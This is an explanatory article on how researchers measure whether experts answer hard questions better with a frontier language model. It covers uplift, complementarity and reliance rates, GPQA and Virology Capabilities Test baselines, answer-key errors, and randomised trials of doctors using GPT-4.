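# Do experts answer hard knowledge questions better with a frontier language model, and how is the difference measured?

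## What is compared, and how the gain is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Researchers in medicine, biology and other technical fields have tested whether specialists answer difficult questions better when they can consult one. In a typical study, one group of specialists answers a set of questions without a model, a comparable group answers the same questions with one, and the researchers compare the scores. Some studies also test the model alone. This third score often changes the conclusion, because specialists with a model can score much higher than specialists without one and still score lower than the model alone.

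### Hard questions and experts

A hard knowledge question has a checkable answer, takes specialist training to answer, and can't be answered with a quick web search. GPQA is a well-known set of such questions, in multiple-choice form, covering biology, physics and chemistry. The answers need to be hard to find online because people in the comparison group can usually search the web. If they could find the answers in a minute, we would learn little about expertise or the model. Diagnostic cases in medicine fit the definition less well because graders often give partial credit for reasoning. Most of the formulas below still work when the score is a share of available points, but the equation that splits the assisted score in two works only when each answer is either right or wrong.

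An expert is a person with professional or doctoral training in the field of the question, and a novice is anyone without it. A virologist, for example, is an expert on cell culture but a novice on quantum optics. Studies use different criteria for expertise (a medical licence, a doctorate, some years of practice), so each study's criterion needs to be stated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, calls for reporting participants' expertise and familiarity with AI, on the grounds that the effect of AI varies considerably with each.

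Much of the wider research on how people use AI advice does not involve experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Several measures in this section come from that research, but its findings about behaviour may not apply to experts, such as a cardiologist reading a heart tracing.

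### Three conditions and five measures

In the unaided condition, people answer without a language model but usually with ordinary web search or reference works. Their accuracy, the share of questions they get right, is H. In the assisted condition, people have access to a model and give the final answer themselves; their accuracy is T, for team. In the AI-alone condition, the model answers the same questions by itself, and its accuracy is A.

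The baseline is the score from which researchers measure a gain, together with the conditions under which people earned it. An H of 65% from people with an afternoon and a library is a different baseline from 65% in ten minutes with no internet. The people who produced H and T must also be comparable. The surest way to achieve this is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the condition.

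Suppose experts score 65% unaided and 92.4% with a model that scores 96% on its own. Researchers can express the gain in at least five ways.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | T − H | How many more questions in every hundred do people get right with the model? | 27.4 points |
| Accuracy ratio | T / H | By what factor does the share of right answers grow? | 1.42 |
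| Odds ratio | [T / (1 − T)] / [H / (1 − H)] | By what factor do the odds of a right answer grow? | 6.5 |
| Share of the gap closed | (T − H) / (A − H) | How much of the distance from the unaided person to the model does the assisted person cover? | 88% |
| Complementarity gain | T − max(H, A) | By how much does the assisted person beat the better of person and model alone? | −3.6 points |

Uplift is the simplest of these measures. It can be negative, although some researchers use the word only for improvements. The accuracy ratio depends heavily on the baseline. The highest possible ratio is about 1.11 for people who score 90% without the model and about 3.33 for people who score 30%.

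The odds ratio is the easiest measure to misread. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so they go from 65:35 (about 1.9) to 92.4:7.6 (about 12.2). That is 6.5 times as high, although people get only 42% more questions right. For people who start at 90%, the same odds ratio means a rise to about 98%, an uplift of 8 points instead of 27. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the standard model for right-or-wrong outcomes, produces them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the effect in its original units alongside a standardised figure such as an odds ratio, which would prevent most of the confusion.

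The last two measures also use the model's own score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments with the same design, interface and pool of participants. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%. In the other, people classified photographs of birds. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews (14 points against 9), but there the combination scored 4 points below the AI alone, whereas with the birds it scored 9 points above the better of the two. The share-of-the-gap formula is usable only when A is clearly above H. In the bird task A was below H, so the denominator is negative and the result, about −113%, is meaningless.

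Complementarity means that the assisted person scores higher than both the unaided person and the model alone, so the complementarity gain is above zero. Vaccaro and her co-authors call this human–AI synergy, and they call the weaker result, T above H, human augmentation. The calculation also works for outcomes other than accuracy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where people and a language model made stock-ordering decisions, the combination averaged 0.5338 against 0.4842 for the better of the two alone, a complementarity gain of 0.0496.

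### Where the assisted score comes from

T on its own does not show how a person used the model. For that it helps to sort the questions into two piles, those the model answers correctly and those it answers wrongly. The first pile holds a share A of all questions and the second holds the remaining 1 − A. Let r be the rate of correct final answers in the first pile and o the rate in the second. Correct answers from the first pile then make up A·r of all questions, and correct answers from the second make up (1 − A)·o. Every question sits in exactly one pile, so the assisted accuracy is the sum:

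T = A·r + (1 − A)·o

This is only counting and requires no assumptions about how people think. In the invented example, r is 95% and o is 30%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 960 right. The person ends with the right answer on 912 of those and turns the other 48 into wrong answers. The person also corrects 12 of the model's 40 wrong answers, so the total is 924 right, or 92.4%.

The person beats the model only when they rescue more answers than they lose: (1 − A)·o > A·(1 − r). With o at 30%, the person rescues 12 answers, so they must lose fewer than 12 of the model's 960 correct answers (1.25%) to beat it. This person loses 48 (5%), so they would still score lower than the model even if they corrected all 40 of its mistakes.

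Now give the same person a weaker model, with A at 70% and r and o unchanged. T falls to 75.5% and the uplift shrinks to 10.5 points, yet the person now beats the model by 5.5. A better model has produced a larger uplift and destroyed the complementarity, with no change at all in how the person treats its answers. (In practice r and o would probably shift, since the few questions that defeat a strong model may well be the ones people find hardest.)

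Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition and test it on seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final diagnosis. These systems were not chatbots, but r and o can be calculated from the published counts, which is true of few studies. The table gives the results for two of the seven.

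| | Heart tracings | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 840 | 10,580 |
| Clinicians alone (H) | 59.3% | 76.9% |
| AI alone (A) | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Clinicians with AI (T) | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| r | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| o | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| Correct AI answers lost | 102 | 424 |
| Wrong AI answers put right | 72 | 1,199 |
| Uplift | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Complementarity gain | −3.6 points | 3.4 points |

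The endoscopists who judged the colorectal lesions had nearly the same r as the hypothetical expert. They did better because their AI was wrong on more than a quarter of the decisions, which gave them many errors to correct.

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. Those were the three in which the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI; in the other four, the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to intervene. That may partly explain the results at AI accuracies between 70% and 83%. With a model that is 96% accurate, this effect isn't needed to explain a lack of improvement, because so few errors remain to correct.

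The colorectal counts also show that the endoscopists and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. Working alone, the endoscopists were right in 86% of the cases where the AI was right and in only 52% of those where it was wrong. With the AI's output in front of them, they made 654 more correct decisions in the cases where it was right and 295 fewer where it was wrong, for a net uplift of 3.4 points. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated in forecasting and social-science data. Instructing the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. A low o is therefore partly due to bad luck in the choice of questions, and some of it was there before anyone saw the model's answer.

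### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting a model's answer when it is right. Where a question has one correct answer, the underreliance rate is 1 − r. However, 1 − o includes both overreliance and failed corrections, as when a person facing four options rejects the model's wrong answer but picks another wrong one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the final answer can also be one that neither the person nor the AI had first proposed.

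The overall rate at which people follow the model is a poor substitute for separate rates for its correct and incorrect answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. Opposite effects can also cancel out in average accuracy. In experiments with more than 1,500 participants, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that the AI's explanations raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the net improvement was minimal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI support by people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

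The two rates also carry very different weights. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, the AI was set to be right on 75% of trials, so r counted three times as much as o. Between the first and last forms of presentation, r rose from about 68% to 77%, while o fell from about 44% to 36%, a ​change the experimenters could not distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about 5 points, to about 67%. People had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its good advice from its bad, and they would still have scored higher, at 75%, by following it every time.

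The obvious remedy for overreliance is verification effort, the time and work a person spends checking a model's answer before accepting it. This effort has to raise o without lowering r. When a model is right 96% of the time, the person checks 24 correct answers for every wrong one, and might mistakenly change any of those correct answers.

Published rates of overreliance need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. Some count every question the AI got wrong. Others, following what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, count only those that the person had first answered correctly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly looks only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the heart tracings, the choice of total reverses the conclusion. The clinicians ended up wrong in 71% of all cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of all cases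 where it was right, which looks like heavy overreliance. But in cases where exactly one of the two was right at the start, the clinicians gave up a correct answer of their own in 14% and kept a wrong one in 59%, so they seem too reluctant to change their answers. The first pair of rates fits the equation for T. The second is a better guide to how people handle disagreement, but it requires a first answer recorded before the AI's output appears, and many uses of a chatbot leave no such record.

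### Why the AI-alone score matters

Without an AI-alone condition, a reader cannot tell whether the person added anything to what the model could do. In the invented example, the person scores 65% unaided and 92.4% assisted, an uplift of 27.4 points. If the model alone scores 96%, the person has lowered its score by 3.6 points. But a person with r at 98% and o at 70%, working with a model that scores 80% alone, also reaches 92.4% and has raised the model's score by 12.4 points. If both people score 65% unaided, the uplift is the same.

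Most experiments don't measure how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI, which includes language models. Only 171 of those results, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Over all the results, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two. The newer figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits, results varied widely between experiments, and the few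 studies that measured the AI alone may differ from the rest. But the pattern is harder to dismiss because the two reviews agree and have almost no experiments in common.

Uplift is still a useful measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 review. For example, a hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis cannot use AI alone, so T − H is the relevant figure for its purchasing decision.

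A is also difficult to use in practice when the AI is a chatbot, because researchers normally measure it in a separate run with their own prompt, while people in the assisted condition write their own prompts and may see different answers. The equation for T still holds if researchers sort the questions by the results of the separate run, but r and o then reflect both people's judgement and differences in the answers they saw. A low r could mean that people rejected good answers or that their prompts never produced them.

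## Experts working without AI on GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test

Most comparisons between people and models on hard science questions use the 65% that specialists scored on GPQA in 2023. The specialists answered the questions before the set was final, and their answers helped determine which questions stayed in.

### How GPQA's authors obtained an expert score

For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues (2023) recruited 61 specialists through the freelancing site Upwork, all of whom held or were working towards a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the correct answer. Another expert in the field answered it and sent back comments, and the writer revised it. A different expert and three people from other fields then tried to answer the revised version.

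These three novices, whom GPQA calls non-experts, were specialists in another science and knew how to read a technical paper. They could search the web freely but could not use a language model.

Contractors earned roughly $95 an hour on average, including bonuses. Experts and novices earned more for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try hard. Question writers earned more when experts answered correctly and novices didn't, so some of the gap between experts and novices is by design.

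The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the novices 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that the novices spent more than 30 minutes on an average question. Clever outsiders who searched for half an hour therefore scored only about nine points above chance, which is good evidence that the questions need specialist training.

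After answering, the experts saw the official answer with its explanation and commented on both. When Rein and colleagues discounted the wrong answers that experts clearly recognised as their own mistakes, at least a quarter of the total errors, the expert score rose to 74%. In the other disagreements, the expert may have been wrong without admitting it, the question may have been ambiguous, or the official answer may have been wrong.

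The 74% is a rough estimate of the share of questions with an answer that specialists accept. It is a poor baseline for a model because it discounts experts' slips, which are still wrong answers, while a model's score gets no such adjustment.

### Why Diamond has a different expert score

Developers now mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the main set's 448 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, Rein and colleagues kept questions that the experts answered correctly and that at most one of the three novices did. They also kept some questions that an expert had missed, provided the expert afterwards understood the mistake. Without that exception, the recorded expert score on Diamond would be 100% rather than the 81.3% reported by LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark results.

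The 81% figure is too high as an estimate of how new experts would do on the same questions. Suppose that 100 questions are equally hard and that any expert has a 65% chance of answering each correctly. Two experts will both be right on about 42 of them. If researchers keep only those 42, the recorded expert score is 100%, but a new expert would still get 65%, because the first two experts were lucky on those questions, which are no easier than the rest. Real questions differ in difficulty, and the rule also removes badly written ones and those that are too hard for most specialists, so a new expert should score somewhat more than 65% on Diamond but less than 81%.

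OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This is about what we would expect from the reasoning above. But the announcement omits the number of experts, the time they had, the resources they could use and how closely each question matched their training, and we would need these details to use the score as a baseline.

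Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used table of model scores, gives 65% as the score of doctoral experts on Diamond, but that figure comes from a larger set of GPQA questions. It also describes Diamond as the 198 most challenging GPQA questions, although the selection rule makes Diamond harder for novices and easier for experts. The top model in the table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%. A reader would naturally subtract the 65% from this, but the two scores are for different sets of questions.

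| Expert score | Questions | Who earned it | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Larger set | GPQA's validators | 31 points |
| 74% | Larger set, with acknowledged mistakes discounted | GPQA's validators | 22 points |
| Just under 70% | Diamond | Experts whom OpenAI recruited | about 26 points |
| 81.3% | Diamond | GPQA's validators, whose answers also selected the questions | 15 points |

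The model is ahead in every row, but its largest lead is twice its smallest. OpenAI's figure is probably the closest to what is needed, despite the missing details, because its experts answered the same questions as the model and did not help choose them. That figure is nearer to 65% than to 81%, so the mislabelled number on the Artificial Analysis page does less harm than it might have. This is by chance, because the two errors nearly cancel here but would not do so as closely on a subset with a stricter selection rule.

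The novices' score on Diamond has the same problem in reverse. The rule keeps a question only if at most one of three novices answered it correctly, so their recorded score cannot exceed one in three, whatever their real ability.

### Models alone, and wrong answer keys

OpenAI first claimed to have beaten doctoral experts on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, when o1 scored 77.3%. The model's scores varied widely by field, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without expert scores for each field, we can't tell whether o1 did better than chemists on the chemistry questions.

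Scores have since risen by 19 points. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores are so close to the maximum. Developers do not seem to be inflating their results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the Diamond scores developers report mostly match its own measurements.

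At this level, the quality of the answer key begins to matter, because each Diamond question is worth about half a percentage point and a score of 96.3% leaves only about seven wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 20 experts, 17 of them with a relevant doctorate, went through all 198 questions. They reviewed step-by-step solutions that a model had drafted from the original explanations, and corrected them where necessary. Recchia and colleagues marked seven questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt.

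If all seven official answers are wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score 96.5%, almost exactly the top score today. GPT-6 Astra also misses seven questions, though not necessarily the same ones. Still, differences of a point or less between leading models mean very little. The true number of faulty questions could also be higher, because Recchia's experts started with a worked solution supporting the official answer, and it is easier to accept a plausible argument than to reconstruct it.

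Other estimates vary widely:

- *Statistical screening.* *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a method from educational testing that compares how weak and strong test-takers respond to each question. It flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same "wrong" option. That could indicate a faulty key, but it could equally indicate a well-made trap, and the paper treats the official answers as correct.
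- *Epoch AI's estimate.* LabIndex relays a figure of about 8% for questions that may be invalid, or some 16 questions.
- *An independent audit.* *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026) claims that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective. The author, an independent researcher, relied partly on language models as judges, and the work has not gone through peer review.

The last estimate is hard to reconcile with the scores. If a quarter of the official answers were wrong, a model could reach 96% only by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the answers in training, which is possible because the test has been public since 2023. But a question can also be defective, for instance by leaving out a quantity, and still have an obvious intended answer. On this evidence, it seems more likely that between 3% and 8% of the official answers are wrong.

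Answer-key errors on that scale lower an unaided expert's score by a few points at most, so they can't explain why experts score about 26 points less than the best model. They distort any measurement of whether an expert can correct the model much more seriously. If four of a model's seven apparent errors come from faulty keys, the expert has only three real errors to find and can gain a point on each of the other four only by choosing a wrong answer.

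The problem is larger in Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, concluded that about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

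For the physics questions, experts in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined answers that graders had marked wrong. Most of the errors were in the benchmark. After the experts removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because an audit that starts from answers marked wrong will miss faulty answer keys that the model happened to match.

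### Virologists on questions in their own specialty

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers the practical laboratory work of finding out why an experiment with a virus has gone wrong. Götting and colleagues (2025), working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, built it from questions written by virologists with doctoral training. Some of the 322 questions include images, and many depend on knowledge that people learn by working in a lab and seldom write down.

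For the Virology Capabilities Test, Götting and colleagues matched questions to people's expertise more closely than GPQA did. Virologists stated which areas they had worked in, and each received questions only from those areas. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet and other reference material, but not language models or colleagues. On average they answered 22.1% correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model, without human help, answered 43.8% correctly.

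o3's lead over the virologists, 43.8% to 22.1%, is only approximate because the virologists answered different sets of questions, and some sets may have been harder than others. Götting and colleagues also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions, and o3 scored higher than 94% of them. This comparison is fairer, although each virologist's score depends more on chance because it comes from far fewer questions than the model's.

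In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. He found a similar ratio on the VCT questions that need no image, with o3 scoring twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models matched or beat the expert score on GPQA's biology questions. These results are from spring 2025, and current frontier models very probably score higher on the VCT.

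Experts scored 22% on Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions in their own specialty, compared with 65% on GPQA. Much of the difference comes from the format. A GPQA question has one correct option out of four, while a VCT question lists statements, any number of which may be true. A VCT answer counts as correct only if the person selects every true statement and no false one.

Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance of getting the whole question right is p⁵. A person who guesses has a p of 50% and scores about 3%. A person who judges 74% of statements correctly scores 22%, and one who judges 85% correctly scores 44%. The virologists and o3 got almost exactly these last two scores, respectively. The calculation is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and a misunderstanding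 usually affects several statements at once. But it shows how an advantage of 11 points, or 15%, in judging individual statements can double the score on the test.

The format makes lucky guesses rare and reflects laboratory work, where a procedure with one wrong step out of five may well fail. But it also means that VCT scores don't show how much virology a person knows and aren't directly comparable with GPQA scores.

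A low expert score may also mean that specialists disagree about the answers. If laboratories handle a problem differently, a competent virologist may reject one statement that the question writer accepts and, under the Virology Capabilities Test's all-or-nothing marking, get the whole question wrong. If a virologist who makes no mistakes differs from the official key on 5% of statements for legitimate reasons, they would score about 77% on five-statement questions. GPQA could estimate such disagreement from the comments experts made after seeing the official answer.

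### A panel of experts as the baseline

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a different kind of baseline. The test has 99 problems in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. A problem might supply genetic sequencing data and ask which organ the cells came from. The person or model has to analyse the data, and graders look only at the final answer.

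The problem writers took the answers from known facts about the samples, such as the result of a separate laboratory test, rather than from another scientist's interpretation of the data. They also had to show that the data contained the evidence needed to reach the answer. A problem can therefore have a reliable answer even if no human expert can find it. GPQA's method does not allow this, because a question that every expert gets wrong looks the same as one with an incorrect answer key.

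Anthropic gave each problem to up to five experts and classed the 76 that at least one expert solved as human-solvable. It re-examined the rest, removed four as faulty and classed the remaining 23 as human-difficult.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable problems and 23.5% on the human-difficult ones. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30% on the human-difficult ones. Anthropic writes that its models are on a par with human experts and outperform panels of five on a meaningful share of the difficult tasks.

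The panel's results are hard to compare with these scores because, by definition, it solved all of the human-solvable problems and none of the others, or 77% overall. Up to five experts tried each problem, and the panel got credit if any of them solved it. If each expert had an independent 25% chance on every problem, a panel of five would solve 76%. Real experts tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the average individual must have scored above 25%, but the post gives no individual average. Opus 4.6 averaged about 65% per attempt over all 99 problems, so it could be far ahead of a typical expert and still be behind the panel.

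The human-difficult set is also biased in the opposite direction from Diamond. GPQA Diamond keeps questions that experts got right, which raises the recorded expert score. Anthropic set aside problems that experts got wrong, so the expert score on them is zero. Presumably the experts missed some of these 23 problems by chance, and a new panel would solve a few. The difference between the model's 30% and the experts' zero therefore overstates how far the model surpasses people.

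Claude's results were also less consistent on the human-difficult problems. Each model tried every problem five times. Of the human-solvable problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% on four or five attempts. Of the human-difficult problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% on four or five attempts and another 44% only once or twice. Anthropic had Mythos Preview do this analysis and judged it sound. A scientist with a new dataset and no answer key would have trouble telling these occasional correct answers from wrong ones.

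### The missing assisted condition

All of these scores come from testing people and models separately. No published study appears to have compared specialists using a language model with specialists working unaided on GPQA, the VCT or Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers have tested novices with AI on the virology questions and crowd workers with AI on GPQA, but how experts score with AI is still unknown on the tests that people cite most often when they compare experts with models.

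The closest evidence comes from another part of Recchia and colleagues' work, which used medical exam questions. They chose 319 questions so that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 would get only 20% right. Clinicians read the model's full answer, searched online if they wished, and gave their own answer, spending a median of 29 minutes. One medical resident answered all 319 questions and matched the official answer on 52%. Nine others split the same questions in a second round, and each matched the official answer on 51% to 59% of theirs.

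The clinicians did much better than the model, but nobody answered the questions without it, so the model may have helped or hurt them. The researchers had also chosen the questions because the model had failed on them, whereas a frontier model makes hardly any errors on GPQA for experts to catch.

GPQA Diamond would now be a poor choice for the missing study of experts working with a model. A model that scores 96.3% answers about 191 of the 198 questions correctly and misses seven. An expert who mistakenly changed four of the 191 correct answers, or 2%, would have to correct at least five of the seven wrong ones to beat the model, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those seven. The study could still measure uplift, the improvement in experts' scores when they use the model, which might exceed 20 points if they mostly accepted its answers. But it could hardly detect complementarity,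 where experts and the model together do better than either alone.

Experts would have more room to improve on the model's answers on the VCT than on GPQA, at least with a model like o3 that misses over half of the VCT questions. But careless checking would spoil many correct answers, because one wrong judgment about a statement makes the whole answer wrong. If an expert had a 3% chance of wrongly changing each statement in a correct five-statement answer, 14% of the model's correct answers would end up wrong.

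## Doctors with and without a chatbot on difficult cases

Ethan Goh of Stanford University and his colleagues ran two randomised trials that compared doctors alone, doctors with OpenAI's GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone on the same cases. This three-way comparison is missing for GPQA and the virology test. In the trial on diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors without it and well below GPT-4 alone. In the trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

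Both trials took place between November 2023 and April 2024. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is now outdated, so its scores are weak evidence of what a current chatbot could contribute. How the doctors used it may stay relevant for longer, although many of them had hardly used a chatbot before.

### The diagnosis trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied 50 US-licensed doctors recruited through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. All had trained in internal, family or emergency medicine. Twenty-six had finished their specialist training (attendings) and 24 were still in it (residents). They had a median of three years in practice, so they were fairly junior experts. Residents received $100 for taking part and attendings up to $200.

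The researchers randomly assigned 25 doctors to each group. Both groups could use whatever they normally consult at work, such as Google or UpToDate, an online medical reference. The assisted group could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, while the control group was told not to use any language model. The researchers gave everyone an hour to work through up to six cases and told them to put quality ahead of finishing every case.

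The cases described real patients and came from a collection that researchers had used in 1994 to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases and extremely rare diseases, and used plain descriptions in place of phrases that would give away the diagnosis.

For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. A plausible diagnosis earned 1 point. Findings and next steps earned 0, 1 or 2 points depending on how correct they were, and the final diagnosis earned up to 2. The final diagnosis was worth only about a tenth of the total, so a doctor could identify the disease and still get a mediocre score by giving weak reasons.

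Two doctors graded each answer independently, without knowing which group it came from, and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%. They also graded 18 answers from GPT-4 alone, three for each case, mixed in with the participants' answers. The researchers had refined the prompt for the GPT-4 answers over several rounds.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and between doctors, the gain was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −4 to 8. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 4 or 5 points.

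The result for the final diagnosis alone is even less certain. The odds of an at least partly correct diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If unaided doctors were right in 70% of cases (an invented baseline), that odds ratio would put assisted doctors at 82%, with an interval from 68% to 90%. The trial therefore can't rule out that chatbots help doctors diagnose a good deal better, though it is often cited as evidence that they don't help.

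GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its adjusted lead over the control group was 16 points (2 to 30). The interval is wide because the model answered only six different cases. Goh and colleagues write that GPT-4 significantly outperformed both groups of doctors, but they report a test only against the control group.

A later study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), allows an estimate of the missing comparison between GPT-4 alone and the assisted doctors. It tested a newer model on the same six cases and compared the results with the scores from this trial. The newer model was 18.6 points ahead of the assisted doctors and 4.4 ahead of GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 about 14 points ahead of the assisted doctors. If this estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the control group, its interval would run from roughly zero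 to 28 points. The complementarity gain is therefore very probably negative, at about −14 points on the adjusted figures or −16 on the medians, but its size is uncertain.

The assisted doctors spent a median of 519 seconds on each case, against 565 for the control group. After adjustment, they were 82 seconds faster, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower, so the trial doesn't establish that GPT-4 saved any time.

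### The treatment trial

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested doctors on treatment decisions, which often have several reasonable answers, whereas a diagnosis usually has one right answer. They randomly assigned 92 doctors, 67 attendings and 25 residents, to two groups of 46. The doctors had a median of 5.8 years in training and practice.

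The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), describes most of the methods. Recruitment, payment and the one-hour limit were much the same as in the diagnosis trial. Both groups could again use UpToDate, other medical references and the internet, but only the assisted group could use GPT-4. The assisted doctors were taught the basics of using the chatbot and had technical support.

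The researchers gave each doctor up to five cases adapted from a medical podcast. Doctors received the information for each case in stages, as they would in a hospital, and couldn't change earlier answers. For every case, a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team agreed on a list of acceptable answers and how many points each was worth. Two graders from a pool of three then scored each response without knowing which group the doctor was in.

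The supplement to *GPT-4 assistance* prints one case in full. A 72-year-old woman develops short episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder surgery. Doctors have to decide which tests to order, whether to prescribe a blood thinner and which one, and whether to send her home with a heart monitor. They can score up to 23 points, including 1 for ordering a thyroid test, 2 for recommending the blood thinner, 2 for mentioning the patient's preference and 3 for naming a suitable drug. One doctor whose answers appear in the supplement scored 21. Another, who advised against the blood thinner and gave few reasons, scored 8.

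GPT-4's answers to the same case show what such a scoring list can miss. The model did not give a clear answer on whether to prescribe the blood thinner, although its prompt told it to answer yes-or-no questions directly. It based its choice of drug on the patient's mild kidney disease, which the case never mentions. The list has no deduction for invented facts, and it included both drugs GPT-4 suggested.

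Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment (2.7 to 10.2). A competent doctor could score well below 100%, because the panels credited every reasonable answer they could think of and no doctor would be expected to give all of them. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7% over five attempts at each case, 0.9 points above the doctors who used it (−7.2 to 9.0) and 7.3 points above those who didn't (−0.7 to 15.4).

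The table compares the two trials. Scores are medians, with the range of the middle half of responses in brackets. Differences are adjusted estimates with 95% intervals. GPT-4's median in the treatment trial comes from Brodeur and colleagues.

| | Diagnosis trial | Treatment trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors per group | 25 | 46 |
| Unaided score | 74% (63–84) | 34% (23–48) |
| Assisted score | 76% (66–87) | 41% (31–54) |
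| GPT-4 alone | 92% (82–97) | 42% (33–52) |
| Uplift | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors | 16 points (2 to 30) | 7.3 points (−0.7 to 15.4) |
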